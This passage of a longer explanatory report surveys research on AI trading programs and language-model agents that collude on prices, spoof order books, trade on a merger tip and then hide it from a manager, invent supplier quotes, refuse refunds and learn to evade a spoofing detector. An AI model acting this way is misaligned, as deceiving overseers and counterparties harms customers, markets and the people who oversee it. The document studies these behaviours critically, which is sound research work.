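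A smaller tick thus leaves more room for competition, although it also gives a learning program more prices to try. Christie and Schultz found in 1994 that many human dealers on Nasdaq avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which in effect doubled the tick from 12.5 to 25 cents. Dou and colleagues cite this research among the evidence of collusion in financial markets.

### Programs that plan a bubble together

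The programs described so far traded too little. In a newer paper by the same team, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), programs learn to trade heavily together and push prices away from an asset's value. These programs have an explicit planning module that predicts how today's trades will change the market they face later.

The speculators target positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators all buy at once, which raises the price and attracts these trend followers, who raise it further. The speculators then sell to them at the inflated price. They can also do the reverse, selling first to start a slump and buying back cheaply. Other traders in the model recognise that the price is wrong, but have too little capital to correct it.

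The difficulty for the speculators is getting out. Suppose two of them each bought 2,000 units at £104, and trend followers have since pushed the price to £112. They will earn the following profits, depending on when they sell:

| | Average selling price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and sell together | £109 | £10,000 each |
| One sells first | £111 | £14,000 |
| The other sells afterwards | £103 | −£2,000 |

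Each would therefore like to leave just before the other. Dou calls this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suited both speculators at the start no longer does once the bubble is large. If each expects the other to leave early, neither has much reason to help start the bubble. It is also hard to punish a speculator who leaves early when no large bubble has formed.

According to Dou, the programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, through "compounded price-trigger rules". An ordinary price trigger makes traders retaliate after one suspicious price. A compounded one presumably links several stages, so that a speculator keeps buying, then holds and later sells, only as long as the price has followed the expected path. A program that sold early would knock the price off that path and could lose its share of later bubbles. This would give it a reason to wait if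 it gives enough weight to those later profits.

The programs adopted these strategies when trend following was strong. Goldstein (2026), in slides for the European Central Bank's annual forum, shows the programs inflating a bubble and then causing a crash-like reversal as they sell together. The results resemble what Hall feared from Flo, his imagined trading program that learns to profit by amplifying price swings. They depend on the simulation's assumptions, particularly that trend followers keep responding to price rises after losing money in earlier bubbles. Real investors might learn from their losses or run out of money.

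### What a test on real trades would have to separate

Goldstein says that empirical analysis of these questions is "not readily available given data limitations", and recommends experiments on algorithms instead. He argues that these raise fewer doubts about realism than experiments on human volunteers do. That is true if the programs tested resemble those that firms use. But UK firms have told the Bank of England that they mostly use AI to predict prices, often inside rules-based systems. A Q-learning program that chooses its own order sizes is a poor model of this use.

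Dou and colleagues mention a claim by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that high-frequency trading machines were already showing cooperative behaviour in real markets without human input. The paper gives no data to support this, and trades that look cooperative could also come from firms that use similar models or react to the same news.

Regulators have records of who placed which orders, but these might not be enough to identify collusion. In the model, two competing speculators move the price 67% of the way to the asset's true value, and a lone speculator moves it 50%. The two colluding programs moved it about 58%. An investigator who observed 58% in a real market could not tell whether two well-informed firms were holding back or one knew less than the other. To find out, she would need to know what each firm's program had predicted before it traded, which is in the firms' records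 rather than the exchange's.

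## Simulated trading programs that learned to manipulate prices

Dou's planning programs inflated bubbles together. Other researchers have tested whether a single program whose only goal is profit will learn to manipulate prices on its own. Several programs did, but in simulated markets where their orders moved prices and other traders often followed simple rules that a program could exploit.

### Mizuta's search for profitable trades

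For *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Mizuta, of SPARX Asset Management in Tokyo, wanted a program whose builder had no trading strategy in mind. His program was a list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. There are about 10^381 such lists, so he searched them with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It started with 10,000 random lists, ran each one in a simulated market and ranked them by profit. It kept the best 400, replaced many of the rest with lists spliced from two of those 400, changed some actions at random, and repeated. It ran 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulations in total.

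The market had 900 other traders and one share, with a fixed fundamental value of 10,000. Each trader predicted the share's return from three things: how far the price was from 10,000, how it had moved recently, and random noise. Mizuta drew the weights on these at random, up to a maximum of 1 for value, 100 for the trend and 1 for noise. Suppose the price has just risen 1% to 10,100. A trader with average weights expects, leaving out the noise, a further return of about

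(0.5 × (−1%) + 50 × 1%) ÷ (0.5 + 50 + 0.5) = 0.97%

so she buys even though the share is already too expensive.

With the winning list, the program bought heavily early, which pushed the price up. The trend followers then kept the price rising while the program bought little. The program later sold its shares for more than it had paid. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end at 10,000, so the program could not profit by inflating the price of shares it still held.

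A trader who buys early in a rising market may do much the same thing honestly. The best reason to call this manipulation is that the strategy's profit depended on creating the trend. Mizuta reran the search with the same other traders and the same random choices, but with the program's trades unable to affect prices. The winning list then mostly had the program buy the share when it was below its fundamental value.

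Mizuta ran the whole search only once. The other traders made the same random choices in every simulation, so the program could tune its 800 actions to a market that always reacted the same way to the same actions. Mizuta correctly argued that one run is enough to show that such a program can discover manipulation. But a single run doesn't show how often one would, particularly in a market whose traders pay more attention to value.

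### How a program learns that its orders move prices

Mizuta's rerun resembles backtesting, in which a firm tests a strategy on recorded prices. A program can't learn from those prices how to profit by moving the market, but it might learn this from records of the firm's own past orders, which show how the price changed after each one.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested both that approach and reinforcement learning. In their simulated market, large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every order moves the price by 10p, whatever its size. A trader who buys 20 shares one at a time, starting at £10.00, pays £10.95 on average and pushes the price to £12.00. If she then sells all 20 in a single order at an average of £11.50, she makes £11. If price impact were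 proportional to order size, that sale would push the price back to £10.00 and fetch only about £11.00 a share, leaving almost no profit even before trading costs.

Such a strategy is called a round trip because the trader starts and ends with no shares. In the model, a trade of size v moves the price permanently by θ|v|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale, with δ set at 0.1. A δ of 1 would make the impact proportional to size. The trader also pays a temporary cost that rises with the square of the trade's size.

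The learning program's only inputs were the time, the price and the number of shares it held. One neural network chose the size of each trade, and another estimated how much reward would follow. After 500 training episodes of 21 trades each, the program had learned to buy in the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last. At low and medium volatility, this strategy earned a small but statistically significant profit, averaging 0.0005 per round trip.

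The paper's reward formula makes this result harder to interpret. It adds the value of any shares the program buys, even though buying them costs money, and Tsaknaki and colleagues note that it favours buying at each step. When they reversed the sign, the program sold first. Buying first and selling first are both profitable in this market, so the formula may have led the program into a round trip that happened to be profitable. Training the same program with price impact switched off would help show whether it had learned from its effect on the price.

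The researchers also estimated price impact from simulated records of past orders and used those estimates to calculate the best round trip. With 5,000 records and low volatility, the calculated trade earned 0.0013 on average, more than the learning program did. With only 500 records, it lost money at every level of volatility. A program could therefore learn to manipulate prices from recorded data in principle, but it would need a great many records.

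In 1,000 trials at the highest volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, neither approach made a significant profit, and neither did a strategy calculated with perfect knowledge of the market. If the learning program's average result in those trials was accurate, it would take about 6,000 round trips to distinguish its profit from luck. It is hard to say how realistic this volatility is, because the researchers calculated it for a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, then applied it to each of the 21 steps.

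### Learning to move a benchmark

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), Shearer and Rauterberg studied a trader whose incentives resemble Athena's. The trader holds contracts outside the market, and their value depends on a benchmark calculated from trades in the market. The other traders follow simple rules and have no stake in the benchmark. Some of the manipulator's strategies came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table that Q-learning uses.

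Manipulation made the trader do worse in the market but gain significantly on its outside contracts. Suppose it loses £40 on its trades, other traders lose £10, and the contracts gain £100. Including the contract gain, the market's traders are £50 better off as a group, but whoever is on the other side of the contracts has lost £100. A regulator who looked only at market participants might think the manipulation had helped.

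The manipulation required only real trades and a reward that counted the program's outside contracts, and did not depend on anyone misreading the order book.

### A program that learned to spoof

Spoofing depends on deceiving other traders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a Q-learning program would learn to spoof when given only ordinary trading actions. The program could buy immediately, place an order to buy slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its orders, replace them, or do nothing. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

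The market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast ones who used it to predict prices. After ten simulated days of training, the program earned an average of $61,764 a day with orders of 2,500 shares, and almost twice that with orders of 1,500. A version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned about $400. Byrd concluded that the full version had learned to spoof, because it earned a similar profit to programs he had written to spoof, its profit came mainly from the traders who used the order book, and a spoofing detector gave its behaviour a high score.

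With orders of 2,500 shares, the deception cost the ten order-book traders together about $7 million a day, and the program received less than 1% of this. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the order book, much as most of the gains in the Athena example went to bystanders.

Byrd gave the program actions and information that he had already shown were enough for a spoofing strategy. He neither told it to spoof nor rewarded it for misleading anyone, but it only had to find the right sequence of those actions. That is much easier than finding one among all the orders that a real exchange accepts.

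### How large a penalty has to be

Beale and colleagues' principle depends on whether a program's objective takes enough account of possible penalties. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) provides a simple way to see how much account is enough. Its trader tries to reach a target portfolio by buying and selling two kinds of contract. From one position, a lack of willing sellers blocks the direct route, and the trader can reach the target in two steps by spoofing or in four by trading honestly.

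Suppose each honest step costs 1, the trader earns 1 in every period after reaching the target, and the trader values a reward next period at 95% of one today. The direct route is worth 17.10 minus the cost of spoofing, and the honest route is worth 12.58, so spoofing is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.52.

The paper does not give this calculation, but its results match it closely. A manipulative trade was among the best choices in most positions when it cost 1, the same as an honest trade, but it was never the best choice when its cost rose to 4.53.

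In this model the trader pays the extra cost every time it spoofs. If regulators caught only one attempt in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect on a trader that cares only about average returns. In tests where spoofing worked only one time in ten, it was still among the best choices in several positions, although in some of these an honest trade was just as good.

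As Tsaknaki and colleagues point out, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave the trader ready-made manipulative actions. They also calculated its best strategy from the known rules of the model, so it did not have to learn by trial and error. They chose a layout in which manipulation could be profitable, and acknowledge that it might not be in others. The study is therefore better evidence about deterrence than about whether a program would discover spoofing.

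### Teaching a program not to spoof

A firm can subtract a penalty for spoofing only if its software can detect spoofing. Byrd trained his detector on data from a spoofer he wrote. He cut the simulated traders' activity into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of which came from the spoofer. A neural network then learned to recognise the spoofer's sequences from the type of each action (placing or cancelling an order) and its direction (buying or selling). In tests on about 520,000 sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

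The detector gives the program's last 20 actions a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. When the program closes a profitable position, the reward r becomes

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

So a $1,000 profit counts as $950 if the score is 0.05, but $100 if it is 0.9. In the results below, the last two columns are calculated from Byrd's averages.

| Program | Average score | Daily profit | Profit × (1 − score) | Combined daily loss of the order-book traders |
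|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Unrestricted, rewarded for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | $15,100 | $7.02 million |
| Unrestricted, with the reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $18,500 | $786,000 |

The program with the reduced reward gave up about two-thirds of the spoofing profit but still earned nearly 50 times as much as the restricted one. It also avoided the unrestricted program's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders accepted its false orders.

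Byrd also tried leaving the reward unchanged and instead making the program less likely to choose any action that would raise its score. This gave a lower average score of 0.043 and a slightly higher profit of $21,871.

### What happens when the detector is imperfect

Byrd describes the program with the reduced reward as profitable without having learned to spoof, but he says that he equates spoofing with a high score from the detector. The losses in the table suggest that this definition is too lenient. The order-book traders lost over 50 times as much when trading alongside this program as they did alongside the one that could not cancel orders. The program may have found a lawful strategy that caused them large losses, or a way of misleading them that the detector did not recognise. Someone would have to examine its orders to find out.

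The reward gave the program little reason to stop spoofing completely. It can at most reduce a spoofing profit to zero, which leaves the program no worse off than if it had done nothing. The fourth column estimates each strategy's value under the new reward, but only roughly, because scores vary from trade to trade and the formula does not reduce losses. Ordinary spoofing would still have been worth far more than the $405 from restricted trading. Its average score would have had to exceed 0.993 for it to be worth less.

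Subtracting a fine proportional to the score would be a stronger deterrent, because the reward could then fall below zero. But the rate of the fine would have to be higher for behaviour with a lower suspicion score. To make the restricted program's $405 the better choice, the daily fine would have to be about $81,000 times the score for the unrestricted program, and about $272,000 times the score for the program trained with the reduced reward. If the latter program's strategy is in fact honest, a fine at that rate would deter a useful way of trading.

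A detector's error rate in tests can also poorly predict how it performs once a program is optimising against it. Byrd's detector missed almost none of the spoofing by the program it had trained on, but a program rewarded for low scores from the detector will tend to find the profitable behaviour it misses, even if such behaviour is rare. According to Byrd, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing program that learned to avoid detection by disguising its activity as market making.

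Detection would be even harder in real markets. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) point out that spoofers hide among a vast number of updates to the order book. Byrd could label every sequence correctly because he had written the spoofing program. A firm that trains its detector on court cases would have far fewer examples, all from people who got caught.

### Whether the same thing could happen in a real market

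*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, reviews several of these experiments and concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". The experiments can't show how often it arises, because researchers built the markets to test whether manipulation was possible. Mizuta's simulated traders mostly followed trends, and Byrd's market included traders that relied on the order book.

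Coscia's profits showed that spoofing can fool real traders too, but real traders can also respond. Some left the market while Coscia was spoofing, whereas Byrd's simulated order-book traders kept using the same method however much they lost. A program might still discover spoofing in a market where its victims adapt, but it would probably earn less and have less time to learn.

In a talk, *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (2023), Cartea described an attempt to connect the simulations to real conditions, using a simple model that predicts whether a learning program would spoof based on a few measurable features of a market. When he and his co-authors applied the model's tests to Nasdaq data, they found conditions conducive to spoofing. This is evidence of an incentive to spoof on a real exchange, but it doesn't show that any program learned to do so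 there.

Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that a market maker's trading program spoofs more often when the market maker is more willing to risk holding unwanted shares. Spoofing carries this risk because someone may accept a false order before the program cancels it. A firm that penalises large holdings in the program's objective to limit its own risk may therefore also discourage spoofing.

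Firms also have a legitimate reason to teach programs about price impact. Reinforcement learning is widely used to carry out large orders cheaply, according to Tsaknaki and colleagues. A program can learn to avoid pushing up the price of the shares it is buying only if its training market responds to its orders. The same training could teach it that moving the price is profitable. If the program only has to buy a fixed number of shares, the firm can prevent round trips by not letting it sell. A market-making program is harder to restrict in this way because it needs to buy, sell and cancel orders.

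## Language models told to make money: insider trading and price-fixing tests

The simulated trading programs had to find profitable trades by trial and error, and nothing in them represented the law. But a language model's training text covers cartels, insider trading and the penalties for both. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) includes an exchange in which someone asks GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors. GPT-4 answers that it would not, because collusion is illegal and unethical in many places. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 kept prices well above the competitive level.

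A language model also receives its goal differently. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage has to involve profit. The owner asks for profit later in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Profit is then an instruction rather than an objective in the sense used so far. The unethical optimization principle does not apply directly, because it concerns programs that score many strategies and keep the best one. How the agent behaves depends on how it interprets the instruction, and the owner can tell it in the same prompt to obey the law.

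### The insider-trading test of 2023

Insider trading means trading on important information that the public does not have, in breach of a duty not to use it. For example, a lawyer working on a takeover might buy shares in the target company before the announcement, and whoever sells them to her would miss the rise in price that follows.

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 act as an automated trader at a fictional firm and put it under pressure to perform. GPT-4 then received a tip about an unannounced merger. After trading, it had to explain its trade to its manager. GPT-4 repeatedly traded on the tip and then avoided telling the manager about it, although nobody had instructed it to lie.

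The researchers also varied the standing instructions, from permissive or profit-oriented to strongly discouraging such trades. This substantially changed how often GPT-4 traded on the tip, even though the pressure and the opportunity stayed the same.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that this behaviour does not show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. The prompt supplied the character, the pressure and the temptation, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader. Chance also played a part, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. GPT-4 could therefore have produced a false report in some runs even if it gave an honest one a higher probability.

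To examine these possibilities, Shkolnikov reran a version of the test on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, whose probabilities outsiders can measure directly. After the trade, the model was asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the models' preference for the false answer.

| Change to the prompt | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
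|---|---|---|
| Amy does not already know about the tip | +33 | +13 |
| Alpha must maximise quarterly returns, and hiding the tip keeps the profit | +12 | +9 |
| Alpha must maximise quarterly returns, and hiding the tip loses the profit | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt recommends hiding the tip, as well as giving a financial reason to | +48 | +24 |

The first row is evidence against pure chance, because the models favoured the false answer more when it could mislead somebody. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively.

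The second and third rows are harder to interpret. The instruction to maximise returns made both models slightly less honest even when hiding the tip cost money, whereas a model that was simply calculating how to earn more should have become more honest. The models may have responded this way because their training text associates profit-hungry traders with dishonesty. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models did not reliably identify which answer would earn more.

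The last row shows that a financial motive alone had a much weaker effect than a motive combined with a suggested lie. This is somewhat reassuring for a firm that gives an agent a profit target and no dishonest advice. But if a firm's agent did trade on a tip, learning that the agent was only playing a role would not reassure it much.

### Newer models and more serious crimes

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where the agent had to protect a company's profits and was told to help conceal fraud and violence. Twelve of the models followed the instructions in at least half of the experiments, and nine of those did so at least eight times out of ten. The four that resisted were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2.

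This test measures obedience more than profit-seeking, because the agent could do wrong simply by following instructions, whereas nobody asked for the crime in the insider-trading test. The researchers had also developed the scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they describe when that model first stated that it was covering up crimes for profit. They were looking for a situation that produced misconduct, so the rates do not show how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary work.

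The differences between models are more informative, because all 16 were given the same incentive to misbehave. They suggest that a model's training matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resisted even though it was already old when the study appeared, so resistance does not depend only on how new and capable a model is.

### Two sellers with language models

Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and co-authors had used for Q-learning. The market had two sellers, and a separate copy of GPT-4 set each seller's price. The competitive price was 1.473, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 1.925. Fish and colleagues scaled up the quantities, and in some runs the prices, to make the numbers look natural.

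In every period, each copy received its production cost, its notes from the previous period, and up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and set a price. It had no formula for demand and could not send messages to its competitor. Nobody told it that the competitor was a computer program.

Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority, and the researchers tested two ways of continuing. Both asked the model to explore different pricing strategies, but they differed in emphasis:

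| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| What it emphasised | Avoid anything that would "undermine profitability" | Consider risky or aggressive options, and remember that a lower price usually sells more |
| Prices in the last 50 periods | Far above competitive, sometimes above the joint-profit price | Above competitive, but substantially lower than with the first wording |
| Combined profit | Close to the maximum | Above competitive, but lower than with the first wording |

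These results come from 21 runs per wording, each lasting 300 periods. The Q-learning programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle in the same market, whereas a firm could start using a language model today.

The difference between the two wordings is worrying because neither looks like an invitation to collude. A shopkeeper who wrote the first would probably think she was only asking the model to be careful with her money. The second gave the model no new information, since agents with the first wording consistently answered yes when the researchers separately asked them whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

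Neither wording mentioned the law or fairness to customers, so these runs do not show whether mentioning either would have lowered prices. Fish and colleagues found high prices again when demand varied at random, when one seller's product was better, and when the two sellers used different wordings. They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and reached the same conclusion.

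### What the models wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues could also study the models' written plans, a kind of evidence nobody had for the Q-learning programs. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for mentions of a price war. They found only 239, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 came from agents given the first wording, which had produced the higher prices.

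The researchers tested whether what an agent writes in its plan influences the price it sets next. They returned to an early period of a finished run and replaced the agent's plan with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars. They also erased its other notes in case these contradicted the new plan, then let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

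When the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting and erased the notes in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. The content of the plan therefore affected prices, whether or not erasing the notes also did, though one sentence accounts for only a small part of the high prices.

It is less clear whether the agents had good reason to avoid a price war. On average, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent given the first wording lowered its own price by about 0.010 in the next period, while an agent given the second wording lowered its price by about 0.002. With the first wording, about half of any such change carried over to the period after that. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy.

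The punishment is mild, however. If a rival reacted at the higher of those rates, a seller who permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would eventually see the rival's price fall only to about 1.78. The seller would then earn about 6% more than before the cut, according to the market's demand formula. The measured rates are averages over ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response. Still, the agents may have kept prices high partly because they had written in their plans about the risk of a price war that a modest cut would not have started.

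The result is therefore an odd form of tacit collusion. The agents write in their plans that they expect a competitor to react, an expectation missing from the simplest explanations of the Q-learning results, but the competitor's actual reaction seems too weak to justify it. Reading the models' written reasoning is also an unreliable way to catch collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which surveys this research, cites a study by Lee and Park showing that such monitoring misses it.

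### Dividing markets and raising auction prices

Firms can also collude by dividing products between them. Suppose two firms can both make two products at no cost, and each product's price is £90 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms compete in both products, each sells 30 units of each at £30 and earns £1,800 in total. If they take one product each, each firm sells 45 units at £45 and earns £2,025, and customers pay 50% more per unit.

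*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested language models in a market where firms choose how much of each product to sell, and those quantities determine the prices. The models cooperated and divided the products between them. Firms might also specialise for innocent reasons, such as being better at making different products, so an investigator would have to check whether each firm could have profited by entering the other's market.

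*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies a market closer to financial trading. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices and trade whenever two offers meet, as in an order book. The sellers were agents built on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight could curb the collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could still coordinate prices despite it.

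Colluding sellers often earned less overall than those that coordinated less, perhaps because they held out for prices that too few buyers would pay. If so, profit-seeking does not fully explain the collusion, and an owner who cared only about profit would want to stop it too. A Q-learning program that kept trying both approaches should eventually abandon the less profitable one, but a language model that follows a familiar idea about how sellers make money may not.

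The number of sellers matters as well. For *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), researchers ran groups of two to five sellers, all using the same mid-sized DeepSeek model, ten times each for up to 1,000 rounds:

| Sellers | Average rounds before sustained collusion |
|---|---|
| Two | 195 |
| Three | 208 |
| Four | 542 |
| Five | None within 1,000 |

Calvano's Q-learning programs still captured 56% of the possible extra profit with four sellers, so language models may collude faster than those programs in small markets but less readily in larger ones. Collusion is also easier among five identical sellers than in most real markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that agents collude less when they differ from one another.

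### A simulated vending-machine business

The pricing experiments allow an agent to do little except choose a price. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation with many more opportunities for misconduct. The first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), simulated customers' purchases and emails with wholesalers. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It stocks the machine, answers customers who demand refunds, and finds and negotiates prices with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it.

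In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each receives its own score. If they agree to raise prices, they are colluding explicitly, whereas GPT-4 in the pricing experiment could only observe its competitor's prices.

Under the instructions, Andon will judge the agent "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Andon also told the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. An obedient person might read this last instruction as permission to break ordinary rules, or at least as a sign that the task is a game.

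The score also leaves out most of the consequences that would restrain a real business. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but not the machine's reputation. An agent that refuses a refund keeps the money and may lose nothing. In Beale's terms, the score doesn't include the penalty C, and the simulated world probably doesn't either.

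### What the vending agents did

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in a simulation of competing vending machines. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

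Later models did not become steadily better or worse:

| Model | Price agreements | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Declined to collude, calling it risky | Much less deception in negotiations |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | The only one of three arena models to initiate collusion | Invented a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
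| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented past prices, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol (September 2026) | Did not collude | Invented a quote, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | Did not collude | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business simulations that don't involve vending machines. In the arena, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

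Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 across all six arena games.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the clearest examples of dishonesty towards suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a different supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

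These could in principle be mistakes, since language models often misremember numbers. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible, but applying it relies on Andon's own reading of very long records.

### Whether misconduct earned more money

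The best results did not come from the worst conduct. The following averages are for agents running alone, each over a simulated year:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied, according to Andon |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, and proposed or joined cartels in the arena |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers |
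| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each ran alone here, with no competitor to collude with, so the difference of about $1,950 between them does not measure the cost of giving up cartels. The difference is also smaller than the margin of $2,094 that Andon Labs gives on either side of Opus 5's average.

Astra's result shows that an agent can do very well in this simulation without lying. The ranking does not show that lying was unprofitable, because an honest model could earn more than a dishonest one by being better at business. Andon would need to run the same model with and without the lies to find out whether they increased its profit. The fake soda price did save Opus 5.5 money, because the supplier believed it.

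### Whether the models knew it was a test

Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, which makes its cartel harder to interpret. People lie in poker and form secret alliances in board games without being dishonest elsewhere, and a model that recognises a simulation might treat it as a game too.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave better than it would in real life. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, knowing that its actions did not affect real people could help Opus 4.8 rationalise misconduct, but at other times the model reasoned about what punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed. It rejected one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a different reason: "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

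The reason a model avoids collusion would matter to its owner. A model that expects a penalty may start colluding in a market where it thinks nobody will notice, while one that rejects collusion on principle should be less sensitive to the chance of getting caught. But a stated reason is only more text from the model, so the researchers would have to vary the chance of detection to learn whether the two models actually differ.

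GPT-4 had fewer clues that the pricing experiments were tests, because it saw little except prices, sales and its own notes. Its high prices are therefore harder to dismiss as role-play than a vending agent's cartel is. They are also less clearly wrong, because a seller may lawfully decide independently not to undercut a competitor.

### How far instructions and training helped

Instructions had large effects in these tests. Discouraging language in the prompt changed how often GPT-4 traded on the merger tip, and its prices in the simulated market were lower when the prompt encouraged risk-taking and mentioned undercutting. An owner can therefore easily reduce some misconduct by choosing the prompt carefully, but can also increase it by accident, as happened with the first pricing prompt. The owner would not discover this by asking the model whether it intends to collude.

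The evidence on training is less direct. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected collusion about 30 times. The two models faced different competitors, which could explain why only Opus 5 pursued cartels, but not why Opus 5.5 kept rejecting collusion. Anthropic evidently changed something that mattered, but developers alter many things between versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training a model to behave ethically.

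Whatever the change was, it did not make Opus 5.5 honest in general, because it still invented prices and refused refunds. Price-fixing is a well-known crime that a developer can easily teach a model to recognise. Exaggerating a rival supplier's offer is a common bargaining trick that many people would excuse. A trading agent might likewise learn to refuse anything described as spoofing while still placing orders that mislead other traders in less familiar ways.

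### Experiments and deployments with real money

None of these tests documents a language model fixing prices, trading on inside information or manipulating a market with real money. Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* did use real money in a December 2025 experiment, in which two Claude agents ran a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, one as operator and the other as chief executive, starting with $1,000. Futurism reports that the operator ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business ended in financial ruin. The business failed because it spent too much, rather than because it cheated customers.

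Later models manage simulated businesses far better, so that failure is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real money now. Companies have also begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters, though adoption alone is not evidence of collusion. To detect collusion among such firms, an investigator would need their prompts as well as their prices, because changing a few lines of the prompt substantially changed GPT-4's prices in the simulated market.

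## Who is responsible when no person intended the conduct

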